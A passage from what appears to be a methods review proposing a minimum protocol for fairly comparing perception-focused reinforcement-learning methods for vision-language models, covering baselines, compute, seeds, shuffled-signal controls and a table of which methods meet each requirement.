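Most of the gains remain when rivals test the methods, but they are roughly a third to a half as large as originally reported. Differences in benchmarks could explain part of the drop. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own method than a rival's, which could inflate the original gains and shrink the ones rivals measure. A team without a competing method could provide a better test by training all of these methods with the same code and publishing every setting it tried.

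### A minimum protocol

A fair comparison tests every model with the same questions, decoding and marking rules. On WeMath, for example, the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 36.2 under Zhang and colleagues' strict rule and 61.4 under Xiao and colleagues' multiple-choice setting. Each model should still get the prompt format it learned in training.

The baseline needs the same regularisation as the method and equally careful tuning. In Huang and colleagues' runs, raising DAPO's entropy weight from 0.02 to 0.06 added 2.3 points, almost as much as VPPO's whole gain.

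Researchers should also report an answer-only run on every benchmark. VPPO beat the untrained model by an average of 4.5 points on two sets of general visual questions, but answer-only GRPO gained 3.9. Zhang and colleagues report that PEARL raised the average on seven general and perception benchmarks from 62.1 to 68.0, but they do not report a GRPO run on those benchmarks, so readers cannot tell how much of the gain came from the perception signal.

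An answer-only baseline can mislead if the training setup doesn't suit the model. On Qwen3-VL-8B, GRPO lowered the average from 62.0 to 61.1, while PEARL raised it to 63.5. Zhang and colleagues explain that their 2,048-token limit cut off many responses, so training penalised sound reasoning that hadn't yet reached an answer. They consider the comparison fair because both methods had the same limit, but it is fair only if the limit cut off a similar share of responses for each. If PEARL shortened the model's responses, it would have gained an advantage unrelated to perception, so each method's truncation rate needs to be reported.

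Two methods use equal computation when they take the same GPU time, counting judge models and extra passes, and sample the same number of responses per question. PAPO's 7B run took 42% longer per step than GRPO's, so a fair GRPO baseline would train for 42% more steps.

Developers also need several training runs with different random seeds. If repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the averages of two methods have to differ by about 1.1 points to be significant at the 0.05 level with three runs per method, or by about 0.7 points with five. Averaging eight answers from one trained model doesn't replace repeated training runs.

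Replacing the perception signal with a random or shuffled one tests whether the signal's content matters. VPPO's random-token run is one example. For a method that scores whole responses, a developer can shuffle the perception scores among the rollouts for each question, so that training uses the same scores but they no longer match the responses. Any gain that remains must come from something other than accurate perception.

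Evaluations should also score perception separately from final answers. Zhang and colleagues found that models solved more problems correctly when they did well on the probes. This doesn't show that better perception caused the better answers, because problems with clearer diagrams may also be easier. Ye and colleagues' image pairs, in which the same question has a different answer for each image, would be a stronger shared test.

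A developer can check how much of a gain requires the image by testing every model without images and reporting the chance-corrected retention for each benchmark. Adding a blind-training run makes the check stronger.

A comparison should include more than one model family, because results from different sizes or generations of Qwen don't show whether a method works on models built differently. Zheng and colleagues tested VAttnPO on Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and its gain over GRPO fell from 2.5 points on Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.6 on InternVL3-8B. They also trained their Qwen3-VL baselines from the same starting model, on the same 168,460 questions, for the same 400 steps. However, their main comparison doesn't include PAPO, VPPO or PEARL, so it doesn't show how VAttnPO ranks against them.

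| Requirement | Met by | Partly met by |
|---|---|---|
| Stable baseline with the same regularisation | VPPO against DAPO; Perception-R1's penalty-only run | PAPO, in an appendix |
| Equal computation | VPPO, with equal training time | PEARL, which trained faster than DAPO but used GPT-4.1 to write its probes |
| Several seeds | Ye and colleagues' 3B blind-training study | Xu, for the run without a penalty |
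| Random or shuffled signal | VPPO, VAttnPO | Perception-R1, with up to 20% of the judge's marks flipped |
| Separate perception and reasoning scores | Perception-R1, through a hand audit; PEARL, by counting each kind of error before and after training | PAPO, by auditing errors after training |
| Tests without images | Ye and colleagues | DVRP, for its baselines |
| More than one model family | VAttnPO | – |
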